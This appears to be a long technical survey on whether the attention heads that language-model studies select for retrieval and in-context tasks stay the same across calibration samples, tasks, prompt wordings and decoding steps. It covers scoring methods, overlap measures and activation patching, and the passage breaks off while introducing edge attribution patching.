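# Stability of attention-head selection across inputs and decoding steps in language models

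## Attention heads, head selection and what stability means

A large language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. Most of these models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each token has its own vector of numbers, called its representation, and each layer adds something to that vector. An attention head is one of the parallel units in a layer that reads information from earlier tokens and adds it to the current token's representation. GPT-2 small, an old model that researchers still use for experiments, has 144 heads, while Llama-3.1-8B, a much more capable open model from Meta, has 1,024.

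Attention heads differ in what they do, and much research starts by finding the few that matter for a task. Researchers usually do this once, by running a sample of inputs (a calibration set) through the model, scoring every head, and treating the top-ranked heads as the ones that do the task. Others then keep full memory only for those heads, adjust their outputs to change the model's behaviour, or cite them to explain how the model works. These uses assume that the same heads matter for the next input and for the next token within an output. How far that holds depends on the model, the task, and what exactly has to stay the same.

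### What a head computes

The transformer and its attention heads go back to Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*. A head multiplies each token's vector by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query of the current token encodes what would be relevant at this point in the text, the key of an earlier token encodes what that token can match, and the value is the content that moves if the match is good. The head takes the dot product of the current query q with the key kⱼ of each token j and divides it by √d, where d is the length of the key vectors (without this, the products can get too large for training to work well). Softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive weights adding up to 1, then gives the attention weights:

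aⱼ = softmaxⱼ(q · kⱼ / √d)

The model blocks every token after the current one, so those get weight 0. The head adds up the values in proportion to the weights and multiplies the sum by an output matrix O:

output = O · (a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …)

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) rewrites this computation in a form that makes single heads easier to study. In this form, each head has its own output matrix and works independently of the other heads in its layer. The model adds the heads' outputs to the residual stream, the running vector at each position that all layers read from and add to. Because the outputs add, it makes sense to remove one head and keep the rest. This form also separates where a head reads, which depends on the queries and keys, from what it writes, which depends on the values and the output matrix, so a head can put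 nearly all its weight on one word and still add nothing that affects the next-token prediction.

A head's matrices stay fixed once training ends, but its attention weights change with every text and position. A researcher who has observed a head on one set of texts therefore has to check whether it behaves the same way on another.

### Prefill and decoding

A model handles a request in two stages, prefill and decoding, as *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Serving Systems* (2025) describes. In prefill, the model processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel and produces the first output token from the last position. In decoding, it produces the remaining tokens one by one, feeding each new token back in to get the next. Later tokens need the keys and values of the prompt's tokens, so the model computes and stores these during prefill, as *Optimal Scheduling Algorithms for LLM Inference*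 (2025) explains. This store is called the KV cache. At each decoding step, a head forms one new query and compares it with every key in the cache.

Prefill and decoding give different evidence for head selection. Prefill gives a set of attention weights for every prompt token at once, before any of the answer exists. Decoding gives one set per step, and each set depends on what the model has already written. If someone picks heads at the end of prefill and the answer runs to 200 tokens, the model takes 199 further steps, each with a query that did not exist when the heads were picked.

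### The usual recipe, and the retrieval head

Researchers commonly find heads by scoring each head on each input of a calibration set, averaging each head's scores, ranking the heads, and keeping the top k or all those above a threshold. They then confirm the choice by ablation, switching the chosen heads off and measuring the change in the model's output.

The retrieval head is the best-known result of this method. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*. They drew on CopyNet, an older network that could copy words from its input, and on induction heads, which continue a repeated pattern by finding its earlier occurrence and copying what came next. They reasoned that if some heads continue patterns, others might fetch a requested fact from a long document.

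To look for such heads they used the needle test (Needle-in-a-Haystack), in which the model must repeat a short fact hidden in a long irrelevant text. One of their needles is a sentence about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park as the best thing to do in San Francisco. They chose needles that had nothing to do with the surrounding text, and checked that the model could not answer from what it had learned in training, so a correct answer had to come from the prompt. A head counts as copying a token when that token belongs to the needle and the head's largest attention weight falls on the same token inside the needle. If g is the set of tokens that the head copied and n the set of tokens in the needle, then

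retrieval score = |g ∩ n| / |n|

A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Only the largest attention weight counts, so a head with weight 0.40 on the right token and 0.41 on another gets no credit for that token. The score also ignores what the head writes, so a head can score well whatever its output.

Wu and colleagues ran 600 tests per model. They placed three needles, each with its own question and surrounding text, at 10 depths in texts of 20 lengths between 1,000 and 50,000 tokens. They averaged each head's score over the tests and called a head a retrieval head if its average exceeded 0.1. Only 3% to 6% of heads qualified, while 45% to 73% scored exactly zero. Masking the top-scoring heads hurt performance on the needle test far more than masking random ones.

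People still use the recipe nearly unchanged. Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, ran the original detection script on texts of up to 5,000 tokens, with a threshold of 0.1 for Llama-3.1 and, after pilot experiments, 0.05 for two other model families. Tuning a threshold is fine, but it means that which heads count as a model's "retrieval heads" depends partly on the threshold chosen.

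Which heads are selected also depends on the score used. The decoding method *DySCO* (2026) uses a different score, which measures how much attention runs from the question to the relevant context in realistic long documents. Scores also differ for in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a compact encoding of the task, and found little overlap. Two lists of heads for nominally the same ability can therefore differ even when both are stable.

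The confirming step can go wrong in how heads are ablated and in what they are compared with. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) defines ablation as setting a head's output to zero, and counts a head as task-specific only if removing it badly hurts the task and barely affects unrelated ones. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found existing code that zeroed values in the wrong place, after the output matrix had already mixed the heads together, so it erased a slice of every head's contribution. On GPT-2 small, the per-head effects from this faulty method had a correlation of 0.057 with the correct ones, and the two top-five lists had no head in common. Some layers matter more than others regardless of which heads are removed, so *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) compares the chosen heads with an equal number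 of other heads from the same layers.

### Choosing once, per prompt or per token

The recipe above is static selection, which means choosing a set of heads once from averages over a calibration set and using it for every input and step. Per-input selection means choosing the set again for each prompt and keeping it for the whole output. Per-step selection means choosing the set again at each decoding step.

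*Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines the per-step version precisely for retrieval heads. It keeps the two conditions of the original score but drops the division by the needle's length, since a single step involves a single token. A head scores 1 at a step if it copies the token the model is producing and 0 if it doesn't. The paper calls the heads that score 1 the dynamic retrieval heads for that step. Because the definition depends on the output token, we can identify these heads only after the model has taken the step. That is fine for measurement, but a system that needs them before the step has to predict them.

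A toy example shows what averaging can hide. It has three heads and answers of four tokens. Half the inputs are of kind 1 and half are of kind 2. In the table, 1 means that the head copies the token and 0 means that it does not.

| Head | Kind 1, tokens 1 to 4 | Kind 2, tokens 1 to 4 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 1 0 0 | 1 1 0 0 | 0.50 |
| B | 1 1 1 1 | 0 0 0 0 | 0.50 |
| C | 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 1 | 0.25 |

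Heads A and B have the same average, but A is active on the first half of the tokens in every input, while B is active on all the tokens in half of the inputs. If only one head can be selected at a time, static selection must take A or B, and either covers four of the eight tokens. Per-input selection takes B for kind 1 and A or C for kind 2, which covers six. Per-step selection covers all eight. Per-input selection improves on static selection because of heads like B, and per-step selection improves further because of heads like A and C, which are active on only part of an answer.

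The original threshold has this ambiguity. In the conference version of their paper, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain an average above 0.1 in one place as copying in at least 10% of the test cases and in another as retrieving at least 10% of the target tokens. The first explanation describes a head like B and the second a head like A, but the two can have the same average. Their second measure, activation frequency, distinguishes them. It is the share of tests in which a head copies at least one token, which is 1 for A and 0.5 for B. Using this measure, they found that some retrieval heads are always active and others depend on the context. Neither measure, however, would distinguish A from a head that copied tokens 1 and 2 in one input and tokens 3 and 4 in the next.

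### Activity, rank and causal effect

A claim that attention heads are stable or unstable may concern a head's activity (whether it shows its characteristic behavior on a given token), its place in a ranking, or its causal effect (how removing it changes the output). Any one of these can stay stable while another changes. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (Bali, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different question, whether two models trained separately from different random starting points end up with similar heads.

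The toy heads show the difference between stable activity and stable rank. A new calibration set with the same mix of inputs gives exactly the same ranking, although B's activity still varies as much between inputs as before. Getting the same list from a repeated calibration therefore doesn't show whether the heads on it are active for a given input. If the mix changes to three inputs of kind 1 for every seven of kind 2, B's average falls to 0.30 and C's rises to 0.35, while A's stays at 0.50, as it does in any mix. B drops from joint first to last, although no head has changed its behaviour on any input.

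Measuring causal effect in this example requires one more assumption, for instance that a single active head is enough for the model to get a token right. Removing A then causes no errors on inputs of kind 1, because B covers the same tokens, but it causes errors on the first two tokens of inputs of kind 2. Removing B causes errors on tokens 3 and 4 of kind 1, and removing C causes errors on tokens 3 and 4 of kind 2. Removing any one head therefore causes errors on two of the eight tokens, even though C has half the score of the others. A's causal effect differs between the two kinds of input, although its activity is identical on every input. Removing A and B together causes errors on six tokens, more than the four obtained by adding their separate effects.

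Real heads behave like this too, at least in some respects. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) studies needle tests in which the answer shares no words with the needle. In one example, two heads both attend to "Eiffel Tower" in a text where the right answer is "Yuki". The first gives the phrase a weight of 0.30 but writes nothing in the direction of the answer. The second gives it a weight of only 0.08 but pushes the output strongly towards "Yuki". A score based only on attention picks the first head, even though the second contributes to the answer. In an experiment on Qwen3-8B, removing the five heads that scored highest for copying on this kind of test did not lower the measure of answer quality, which went from 0.401 to 0.428. The model did not need those heads for the task, although the score counted them as active.

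Huang gives a case where the ranking of heads is very stable but their causal role remains in doubt. Using the corrected ablation, Huang ranked all 144 heads of GPT-2 small by how much their removal hurt a simple word-copying task, once on each half of 200 examples. The two rankings had a rank correlation of 0.974. Removing the top five heads from the first half also had a large effect on the second half, well beyond that of removing random heads and beyond that of removing heads from the same layers. However, Huang found no significant difference between the damage to copying and the damage to an arithmetic task (p = 0.078, and 0.274 in a larger rerun), so these heads may not be specific to copying. Four of the five are in the first two layers, where removing heads might disrupt almost any task. A ranking by ablation can therefore repeat very well on new examples of one task even when the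 top heads are ones the model needs for every task.

### Measuring agreement

The Jaccard index is the size of the overlap of two sets divided by the size of their union. It is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. When two lists of equal size partly overlap, the index is lower than the fraction of heads they share. For example, two top-five lists that share four heads have a union of six, so their index is 0.67, even though they share 80% of their heads. Two random sets of 20 heads out of 1,024 share 0.4 of a head on average, which gives an index of about 0.01. A value of 0.35 therefore means that the sets differ substantially but overlap far more than expected by chance.

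Rank correlation compares whole orderings. The usual version, Spearman's, takes the difference D between each head's two ranks and, for m heads without ties, computes

ρ = 1 − 6 ΣD² / (m(m² − 1))

Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. Its weakness here is that it counts every head, including the many that do nothing relevant. If the heads ranked 1 to 5 among the 144 in GPT-2 small swap places with those ranked 6 to 10, the top-five lists have no head in common, but ρ is still 0.9995. *Specialist Mediators* (2026) gives a milder example. It ranks model components, not only attention heads, on two halves of a calibration set of 256 items. The rank correlation is 0.978, and the Jaccard index is 1.00 for the top three, 0.67 for the top five and 1.00 for the top eight. The top-five lists differ by one component, so the selection looks less stable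 with a cutoff of five than with a cutoff of three or eight.

Coverage is the fraction of the heads active at a step that belong to a given static set. Unlike the Jaccard index, it doesn't penalize idle heads in the static set. For the toy heads and the static set {A, B}, coverage averages 0.75 over the eight tokens, while the Jaccard index averages 0.50. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) reports a similar gap for one pair of head sets, with 78.7% on a coverage measure and 56.4% on the Jaccard index.

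A static list of heads can have a low Jaccard index with the active heads and still contain most of them. Lin and colleagues compared the heads active at each step in Llama-3.1-8B with static lists of different lengths. The Jaccard index fell from 0.35 for the top 20 heads to 0.12 for the top 100. They take this as a sign that even a broad static list leaves out most of the per-step heads, but their figures suggest the opposite. An average of 13.0 heads were active at each step, and the union of any set with a list of 100 contains at least 100 heads, so the overlap must average at least 12.4 heads to give the reported index of 0.1236. If both averages cover the same steps, the top 100 contained at least about 95% of the active heads, and the index is low mostly because the other 87 or so listed heads were idle. The same calculation gives a lower bound of 54% for the top 20.

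Coverage has the opposite bias because it can only rise as the static list grows. A list of all 1,024 heads would have perfect coverage but would be useless. A hundred heads is about a tenth of this model's heads, so 95% coverage is far better than chance, but a hundred is many more than the handful people usually mean by "the heads that do a task".

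## Whether new samples, tasks and prompts select the same heads

The simplest way to check a list of heads is to repeat the selection on new inputs. If the second list is very different, the first was partly luck, and there is little point in asking whether it holds for a particular prompt or token. Researchers who use attention heads to search documents have run this check several times and mostly found similar lists.

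### Repeating the calibration on one task

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, score heads differently from Wu and colleagues. They give the model some documents followed by a question, and measure how much attention runs from the question to the documents that contain the answer. For a head h and a question of |q| tokens,

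QRscore(h) = (1/|q|) × (total attention from the question's tokens to the relevant documents' tokens)

A score of 0.2 means that, averaged over the question's tokens, a fifth of the head's attention goes to the right documents. The model doesn't have to generate any text, so the score can be measured entirely during prefill. Unlike the original retrieval score, this one also counts partial attention.

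To test the method's stability, they drew three sets of 128 questions from Natural Questions, a standard question-answering dataset, with no question in more than one set. They then took the top 64 heads from each set. In Llama-3.1-8B, the three pairs of lists shared 51, 51 and 53 heads. In Qwen2.5-7B, they shared 50, 53 and 57. For comparison, a head on one random list of 64 has a 64 in 1,024 chance of being on another, so two random lists for the Llama model share on average

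64 × 64 / 1,024 = 4 heads

Qwen2.5-7B has 784 heads, which raises the overlap expected by chance to 5.2 heads. The real lists therefore overlap about ten to thirteen times as much as random ones. Their Jaccard indices range from 0.64 to 0.80, so between 7 and 14 of the 64 heads still change from one set of questions to another.

This turnover hardly affected re-ranking, the task Zhang and colleagues wanted the heads for, which means sorting the documents that an initial search has found. They tested it on BEIR, a collection of search benchmarks from many fields, using a measure from 0 to 100 that is higher when relevant documents are nearer the top. The three Llama lists scored 49.8, 49.7 and 49.9, and the three Qwen lists scored 44.2, 44.4 and 44.5. Their re-ranker uses only 16 heads in models of this size, so changes further down the list can't affect it. The choice of heads does still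 matter. On a version of the benchmark with the documents in random order, 16 random heads in the Llama model scored 37.5, while the selected ones scored 47.5.

A head that attends strongly to every document can get a high QRscore without helping to tell the documents apart. Tran, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking*, therefore compare a head's attention to the right document, s⁺, with its attention to each wrong document, sᵢ⁻:

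score(h) = exp(s⁺/t) / (exp(s⁺/t) + Σ exp(sᵢ⁻/t))

The temperature t controls how much small differences in attention affect the score, which approaches 1 when a head clearly favours the right document. Calibration uses 1,000 questions, each with one right document and 49 similar wrong ones, and keeps only eight heads.

This short list is stable. In Llama-3.1-8B, two independent sets of 100 questions gave lists that shared 6.5 of 8 heads on average. With 600 questions the average was 7.3, and it stayed there up to 1,000. The remaining disagreement was over a single head at the bottom of the list, because the heads ranked eighth and ninth have nearly equal scores. When one head replaced another, the two heads' scores had a correlation of 0.80 across questions. Tran and colleagues also recalibrated on biomedical, scientific, financial and fact-checking questions. The lists still shared six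 or seven of eight heads, and average re-ranking quality changed by at most 0.3 points.

Tran and colleagues conclude that the re-ranker is insensitive to these swaps, which is true on average but may not hold for a single dataset. They use the temperature only to choose the heads, so a new temperature can change the re-ranking results only by changing which heads are chosen. In the Llama model, lowering it from 0.1 to 0.01 changed the scores on 14 of the 15 datasets by less than a point. On the remaining one, Quora, where the task is to find duplicate questions, the score fell from 82.3 to 74.5. They describe the Llama heads as consistent across temperatures, which is probably true by the usual measures, but the change in heads still made the re-ranker worse at finding duplicate questions.

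Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Attention as Navigator*, report complete agreement from even fewer samples. They study questions that need facts from more than one document, such as who the paternal grandmother of Princess Augusta of Waldeck-Pyrmont was. One document calls the princess the eldest daughter of George II, which leads to the document about him. They look for heads that attend from the question to such linking clues, and they chose a reference list of eight using the 2Wiki dataset. When they repeated the selection with larger and larger samples, they recovered all eight after 100 examples from 2Wiki and after 250 from another dataset, MuSiQue.

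This test was easier than the others because all eight heads come from the 32 in one layer. Two random lists would share 8 × 8 / 32 = 2 heads on average. The probability of a perfect match by chance is still only one in 10.5 million, so the agreement is real, but it only concerns the choice of heads within that layer. The choice of layer has some separate support, since retrieval worked best there on all three datasets tested. The match on MuSiQue is more informative than the one on 2Wiki, because the reference list came from 2Wiki. The model, Qwen3-Embedding-4B, turns text into vectors for search and does not generate text, so the result is not direct evidence about decoding.

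| Study and model | Heads chosen | Shared between calibrations | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | 64 of 1,024 | 51 to 53 | 4.0 |
| Zhang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 64 of 784 | 50 to 57 | 5.2 |
| Tran and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B, 1,000 questions | 8 of 1,024 | 7.3 on average | 0.06 |
| Song and colleagues, Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 8 of 32 in one layer | 8 | 2.0 |

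### Why the average settles while inputs still differ

Tran and colleagues prove a result that helps explain this stability. Suppose that a model has |H| heads, that every score lies between 0 and 1, and that we draw N calibration inputs independently from one distribution. Each head has a long-run average score on that distribution, and the true list contains the heads with the highest long-run averages. Let Δ be the gap between the lowest head on the true list and the highest head off it. The probability that calibration finds exactly the true list is then at least

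1 − 2|H| exp(−NΔ²/2)

A head outside the list can overtake one inside it only if some head's measured average is off by more than Δ/2. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded random numbers, the chance of this for any one head is at most 2 exp(−NΔ²/2). Adding this bound over all the heads gives the formula.

For a model with 1,024 heads, a 95% guarantee requires about 21/Δ² inputs, or roughly 2,100 for a gap of 0.1. Tran and colleagues measured gaps of only 0.0004 to 0.006 between the eighth and ninth heads, and even the largest would require about 590,000 inputs. With 1,000 inputs, the theorem therefore guarantees nothing about their full list. The actual lists agree far better than the theorem guarantees, perhaps because Hoeffding's inequality allows for scores that vary much more than those of real heads. The theorem does fit the pattern of the errors, because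 the head that keeps changing is where the gap is smallest.

The proof doesn't require a head to behave the same way on different inputs, so a stable list can still contain heads like B in the toy example. If a head scores 1 on 30% of questions and 0 on the rest, its average over 1,000 random questions will be within 0.03 of 0.30 about 95% of the time. A larger calibration set makes that average more precise but doesn't make the head more likely to be active on the next question.

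The scores of swapped heads can have a correlation of 0.80 across questions only if both vary from one question to the next. That correlation leaves 36% of the variance in one head's score unexplained by the other's, so the two are close substitutes on average but less close on individual questions.

The recalibration on other subjects is better evidence about the heads themselves. The theorem covers only samples from a single distribution, so it doesn't imply that financial questions and fact-checking claims should select the same heads. They mostly do, which suggests that these heads serve document search in general. The recalibration doesn't show how the heads on any one question compare with the average list. Studies that trace circuits separately for each input can address that.

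### Heads that are active in every context

Wu and colleagues found that average retrieval scores converged after a few samples, so they considered 600 tests per model plenty. But in the same kind of test, many of the heads with stable averages were active only in some contexts.

They showed this by plotting each head's retrieval score next to its activation frequency. The two are linked by simple arithmetic:

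retrieval score = activation frequency × average share of the needle copied when the head is active

A head with a score of 0.2 might therefore copy a fifth of the needle in every test, or two thirds of it in 30% of tests.

In Llama-2-7B-80K, a version of Llama 2 trained further for long texts, the 12 strongest heads were active in every context tested (an activation frequency of 1). The paper's introduction gives the number as 13. In Yi-6B-200K, 36 heads were always active. Both models have 1,024 heads, so the usual 3% to 6% would be roughly 31 to 61 retrieval heads. The always-active heads would then make up between a fifth and two fifths of the retrieval heads in the Llama model and more than half in the Yi model. A static list of the 30 strongest heads would contain only always-active heads in Yi, but more than half of the heads on Llama's list would be active only in some contexts.

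The weaker heads were active only on certain tokens and in certain contexts. For the needle about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park, some heads were active on the whole sentence and others only on a phrase such as "eating a sandwich". This was the first sign that the set of active retrieval heads depends on what the model has to copy. It also suggested that the set changes within a single output, because these phrases come at different points in the answer.

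"Always active" is a weaker description than it sounds, because a head needs to copy only one token per test to have a frequency of 1. The tests also use only three needles, so they vary the length of the text and the position of the fact much more than the fact itself. A head that is active in all of them might be inactive for a fourth needle with different vocabulary.

Wu and colleagues also examined failures, using Mistral-7B-Instruct. When the model invented an answer, its retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token of the prompt, and when it gave an incomplete answer, they missed part of the needle. The list of retrieval heads was the same in successes and failures, so no one could have used it alone to predict which inputs the model would get wrong.

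### Changing the task

Different studies of retrieval often select different heads, but they usually change both the scoring method and the calibration data. Low overlap between their selections therefore doesn't by itself show that realistic search and needle tests use different heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, only 8 of the top 32 heads found by Zhang and colleagues are among the top 32 original retrieval heads, compared with 1 expected by chance. Tran and colleagues found no overlap between their top eight heads in that model and the top eight from the needle test.

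An experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests that the scoring method accounts for much of the difference. They used their own scoring method to select heads on the needle test, then re-ranked documents with those heads. In the Llama model, these heads achieved a re-ranking score of 46.8, close to the 47.5 for heads selected on Natural Questions and the 47.1 for heads selected on a dataset of long chat histories. Heads selected on the needle test with the original retrieval score reached only 43.4. Changing the data therefore lowered the re-ranking score by at most 0.7 points, while changing the scoring method lowered it by 3.4. In the Qwen model, the corresponding drops were 1.2 and 3.5 points. Equally useful lists can contain different heads, so these results don't show how much the selections overlap, but they suggest that the needle test alone doesn't explain the difference.

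The overlap here also depends on the length of the list. Tran and colleagues compared their list with one they made from the same data using QRscore. For the Llama model, the two lists shared only three of their top eight heads but 53 of their top 64, as many as Zhang and colleagues got by repeating their own method on new questions. The two scores select nearly the same large group of heads but rank different ones highest.

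Zhao, Yin and Durrett (2025), in *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads*, kept a copying score and changed the task. They trained Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B to handle longer prompts on three tasks. In the first, the answer is in one paragraph among many. In the second, the model must combine three facts from different documents. In the third, it reads ten documents and a key point, called an insight, and gives the numbers of the two documents that support it. They then treated the retrieval scores of all the heads as one long vector for each task and compared tasks by cosine similarity:

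cos(a, b) = Σ aₕbₕ / (√Σaₕ² × √Σbₕ²)

This measure equals 1 when the heads' scores on two tasks are proportional and 0 when no head has a nonzero score on both. Unlike rank correlation, it gives little weight to the hundreds of heads with scores near zero.

| Pair of tasks | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| One-paragraph and three-fact questions | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| One-paragraph questions and document numbers | 0.44 | 0.74 |
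| Three-fact questions and document numbers | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| One-paragraph questions and insight text | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| Three-fact questions and insight text | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Document numbers and insight text | 0.08 | 0.07 |

The two question-answering tasks use much the same heads, even though one requires more reasoning. The heads for the citation task are less similar to these, especially in the Llama model. For this task, Zhao and colleagues measured two sets of heads: those that fetch the document number and those that attend to the text of the insight inside the document. These two sets are the least alike of all, although both serve a single task. Citing a document requires finding the relevant passage and then producing a number, and different heads seem to do the two jobs. A researcher would therefore get two nearly separate lists of heads for this task, depending on which job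 they scored.

Each task had its own trained copy of the model, so training could explain some of the differences between tasks, but probably not the largest ones. Wu and colleagues found correlations above 0.8 between the retrieval scores of base models and those of their further-trained versions. The similarity of 0.07 to 0.08 comes from two measurements on one task, so different training can't explain it.

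Zhao and colleagues also compared each real task with artificial versions of it, which are much cheaper to produce. Most had a cosine similarity above 0.66 with the real task. The exceptions were purely symbolic versions, in which the model looks up random four-character strings in lists or dictionaries. In one comparison on the three-fact task, 129 heads had a positive retrieval score with the real data, 112 with a realistic artificial version and 74 with a symbolic one. About 76% of the realistic version's heads and 82% of the symbolic version's heads also had a positive score with the real data.

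The same heads can be selected in two models but work better in one than in the other. Zhao and colleagues took a model trained on symbolic data and, for some heads that had scored both in it and in a model trained on real data, replaced their outputs with those from the real-data model. On the one-paragraph task, the F1 score, which measures how closely the answers match the correct ones, rose from 0.48 to 0.73. Replacing random heads raised it only to 0.50. The symbolic training had engaged heads that matter for the real task, but their outputs were much less useful than those of the same heads after training on real data.

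In *Different Heads, Same Fragile Tasks*, Anand, Ilanyan and colleagues used ablation to examine how far tasks share heads. They built eight fact-extraction tasks from 10-K filings, the annual reports that companies submit to the US securities regulator. In three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, they ranked heads separately for each task by a query-focused score, removed the top heads for one task, and measured accuracy on all eight. In each model, removing one task's heads also lowered accuracy widely across the other tasks.

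The obvious explanation is that the tasks draw on a common pool of heads. Another is that some tasks are fragile and fail when almost any important head is removed. Anand and colleagues also found some support for the second explanation. The tasks that collapsed were partly the same in different models, with R² (the share of variance that one model's results explain in another's) between 0.18 and 0.59. Which task's heads did the most damage when removed was hardly consistent between models, with R² between 0.02 and 0.15. A fragile task's failure is weak evidence that the removed heads are specific to that task.

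They also restored the removed heads' original outputs, which recovered a substantial part of the lost log-probability (the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the right answer), and in some cases nearly all of it. Restoring random heads, bottom-ranked heads or other heads from the same layers didn't have this effect. The selected heads therefore carry information about the answer, and a common pool is probably a large part of the explanation. But all eight tasks ask the model to extract a fact from the same kind of document. They are more like the two question-answering tasks that Zhao and colleagues found to be similar than like the citation task, so the result doesn't show that one list would work for every kind of retrieval.

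### Changing the wording

In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy at giving the opposite of a word can differ fourfold depending on how the prompt is worded. They asked whether the model also uses different heads for different prompts for the same task. They compared instructions, such as "The capital city of Japan is", with examples, such as "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:".

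They focused on what they call lexical task heads, whose outputs describe the task in words. To find these, they converted each head's output directly into the words it most promotes. For both prompts above, head 25 in layer 16 promotes "cities" and similar words. A head counts as a lexical task head for one prompt if at least one of its top ten words is on a prepared list of words describing the task. It counts for a prompt style if this happens on at least 10% of the prompts in that style. Among prompts the model answered correctly, an average of 73% of a task's lexical task heads were common to both styles.

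An overlap of 73% is far more than chance would produce. If two lists were unrelated, the fraction of one that also appeared on the other would equal the fraction of the model's heads on that other list, so a typical list would have to contain about 750 of the 1,024 heads to reach 73%. Lists that long would overlap heavily for every pair of tasks, but Yang and colleagues found that unrelated tasks often use distinct sets.

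Two particular prompts might have much less in common than the 73% overlap suggests, because a head counts as shared if it is active on at least 10% of the prompts in each style. If a head is active on exactly 10% of each and we pick one prompt of each style at random, it will be active in both only 1% of the time. The overlap would therefore support reusing the combined list as a set of candidates more than it would support treating every head on the list as active.

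The pool of shared heads stays largely the same when a prompt's wording changes, but other results in the paper show that which of these heads are active, and how strongly, varies from prompt to prompt. Prompts that led to correct answers activated more of the shared heads than prompts that failed, and the heads' outputs were larger. Adding more examples to a prompt also tended to activate more heads and strengthen their outputs. In 14 of the 17 tasks, either the number of active heads or the strength of their outputs rose with accuracy.

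When the shared heads are active, they seem to do the same job whether the prompt gives instructions or examples. Yang and colleagues averaged the heads' outputs over many prompts of one style and inserted them into a bare prompt such as "Japan:", which doesn't state any task. Outputs from instructions and from examples improved accuracy by similar amounts. Outputs from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, didn't have this effect. Related tasks share many of the same heads, but the same head can carry different information for each task. For example, head 25 in layer 16 promotes "cities" when the task is to name a capital and "companies" when the task is to name a product's maker. The inserted outputs recovered between 10% and 90% of performance depending on the task, so for some tasks most of the computation must happen outside these heads.

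Whether the same heads are selected also depends on the kind of head. Earlier work cited by Yang and colleagues found that instructions and examples rely on mostly different function-vector heads, whose outputs don't describe the task in readable words. Yang and colleagues report that "retrieval heads" are common to both prompt styles, but they define these differently from Wu and colleagues. They call a head a retrieval head if its output promotes the correct answer, such as "Tokyo" for the capital of Japan. Because that word isn't in the prompt, the model must supply it from what it learned in training rather than copy it. Their result therefore doesn't show whether the heads that copy text from a long document stay the same when the prompt is reworded.

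A fixed list of heads can also become less useful when the prompt wording changes, because the heads' attention becomes a worse guide to the evidence. Song and colleagues normally begin their prompts with an instruction to find evidence that leads to the next document. They replaced it with one about punctuation and sentence structure and kept the other retrieval settings the same. The share of relevant documents retrieved fell from 95.8% to 83.2% on 2Wiki, and by about two and three percentage points on the other two datasets.

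One misleading example can change which heads are active. Yang and colleagues gave the model the prompt "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", intending it to name each product's maker. Hwasong-6 is a missile, so "North Korea" could be either its maker or its country. The model answered "America" when the right answer was "Dodge". On ambiguous prompts like this one, fewer of the heads associated with makers were active than on prompts with clear examples, and the heads associated with countries were more strongly active. A calibration set of clear examples would have selected the heads for makers, but the model relied more on other heads for this prompt.

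## Circuits traced separately for each input

Recalibration studies compare lists of heads averaged over many inputs, so they can't show which heads a model used for a particular prompt. That requires scoring every component on a single input, which researchers usually do while looking for a circuit, a small set of components and connections that they take to be causally responsible for a behaviour. Most circuits contain MLP blocks as well as heads. An MLP block is the other main part of a transformer layer and processes each token's vector without reading from other tokens.

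### Scoring every component on one input

Activation patching measures a component's causal effect by swapping its output for the one it produces on a slightly different prompt. A standard test is indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to". The right answer is "Mary". The method takes three runs, as Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues describe in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026):

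1. In the clean run, the model processes the original prompt, and the researcher stores every component's output.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes a prompt without the relevant information. For example, the second "John" becomes "Mary", so the right answer is now "John".
3. In the patched run, the model processes one of the two prompts again, but one component's output comes from the other.

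Putting a corrupted output into the clean run tests whether the model needs the component. Putting a clean output into the corrupted run tests whether that component can restore the answer. If L is the log-probability of the right answer, x the clean prompt, x′ the corrupted one and a(x) the component's output, then the effect in the first direction is

effect = L(x, with a(x) replaced by a(x′)) − L(x)

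This is a narrower test than setting a head's output to zero. A head that produces the same output on both prompts has no effect here, even if removing it would hurt the model's performance. The score therefore depends on the corrupted prompt as well as the input.

Patching gives an exact answer for a pair of prompts, but it needs a separate run for each component. Llama-3.2-3B has 700 heads and MLP blocks, so a thousand inputs would take 700,000 patched runs. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects at once using gradients, which measure how fast L changes when a component's output changes slightly:

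EAP score = (a(x′) − a(x)) · ∂L/∂a

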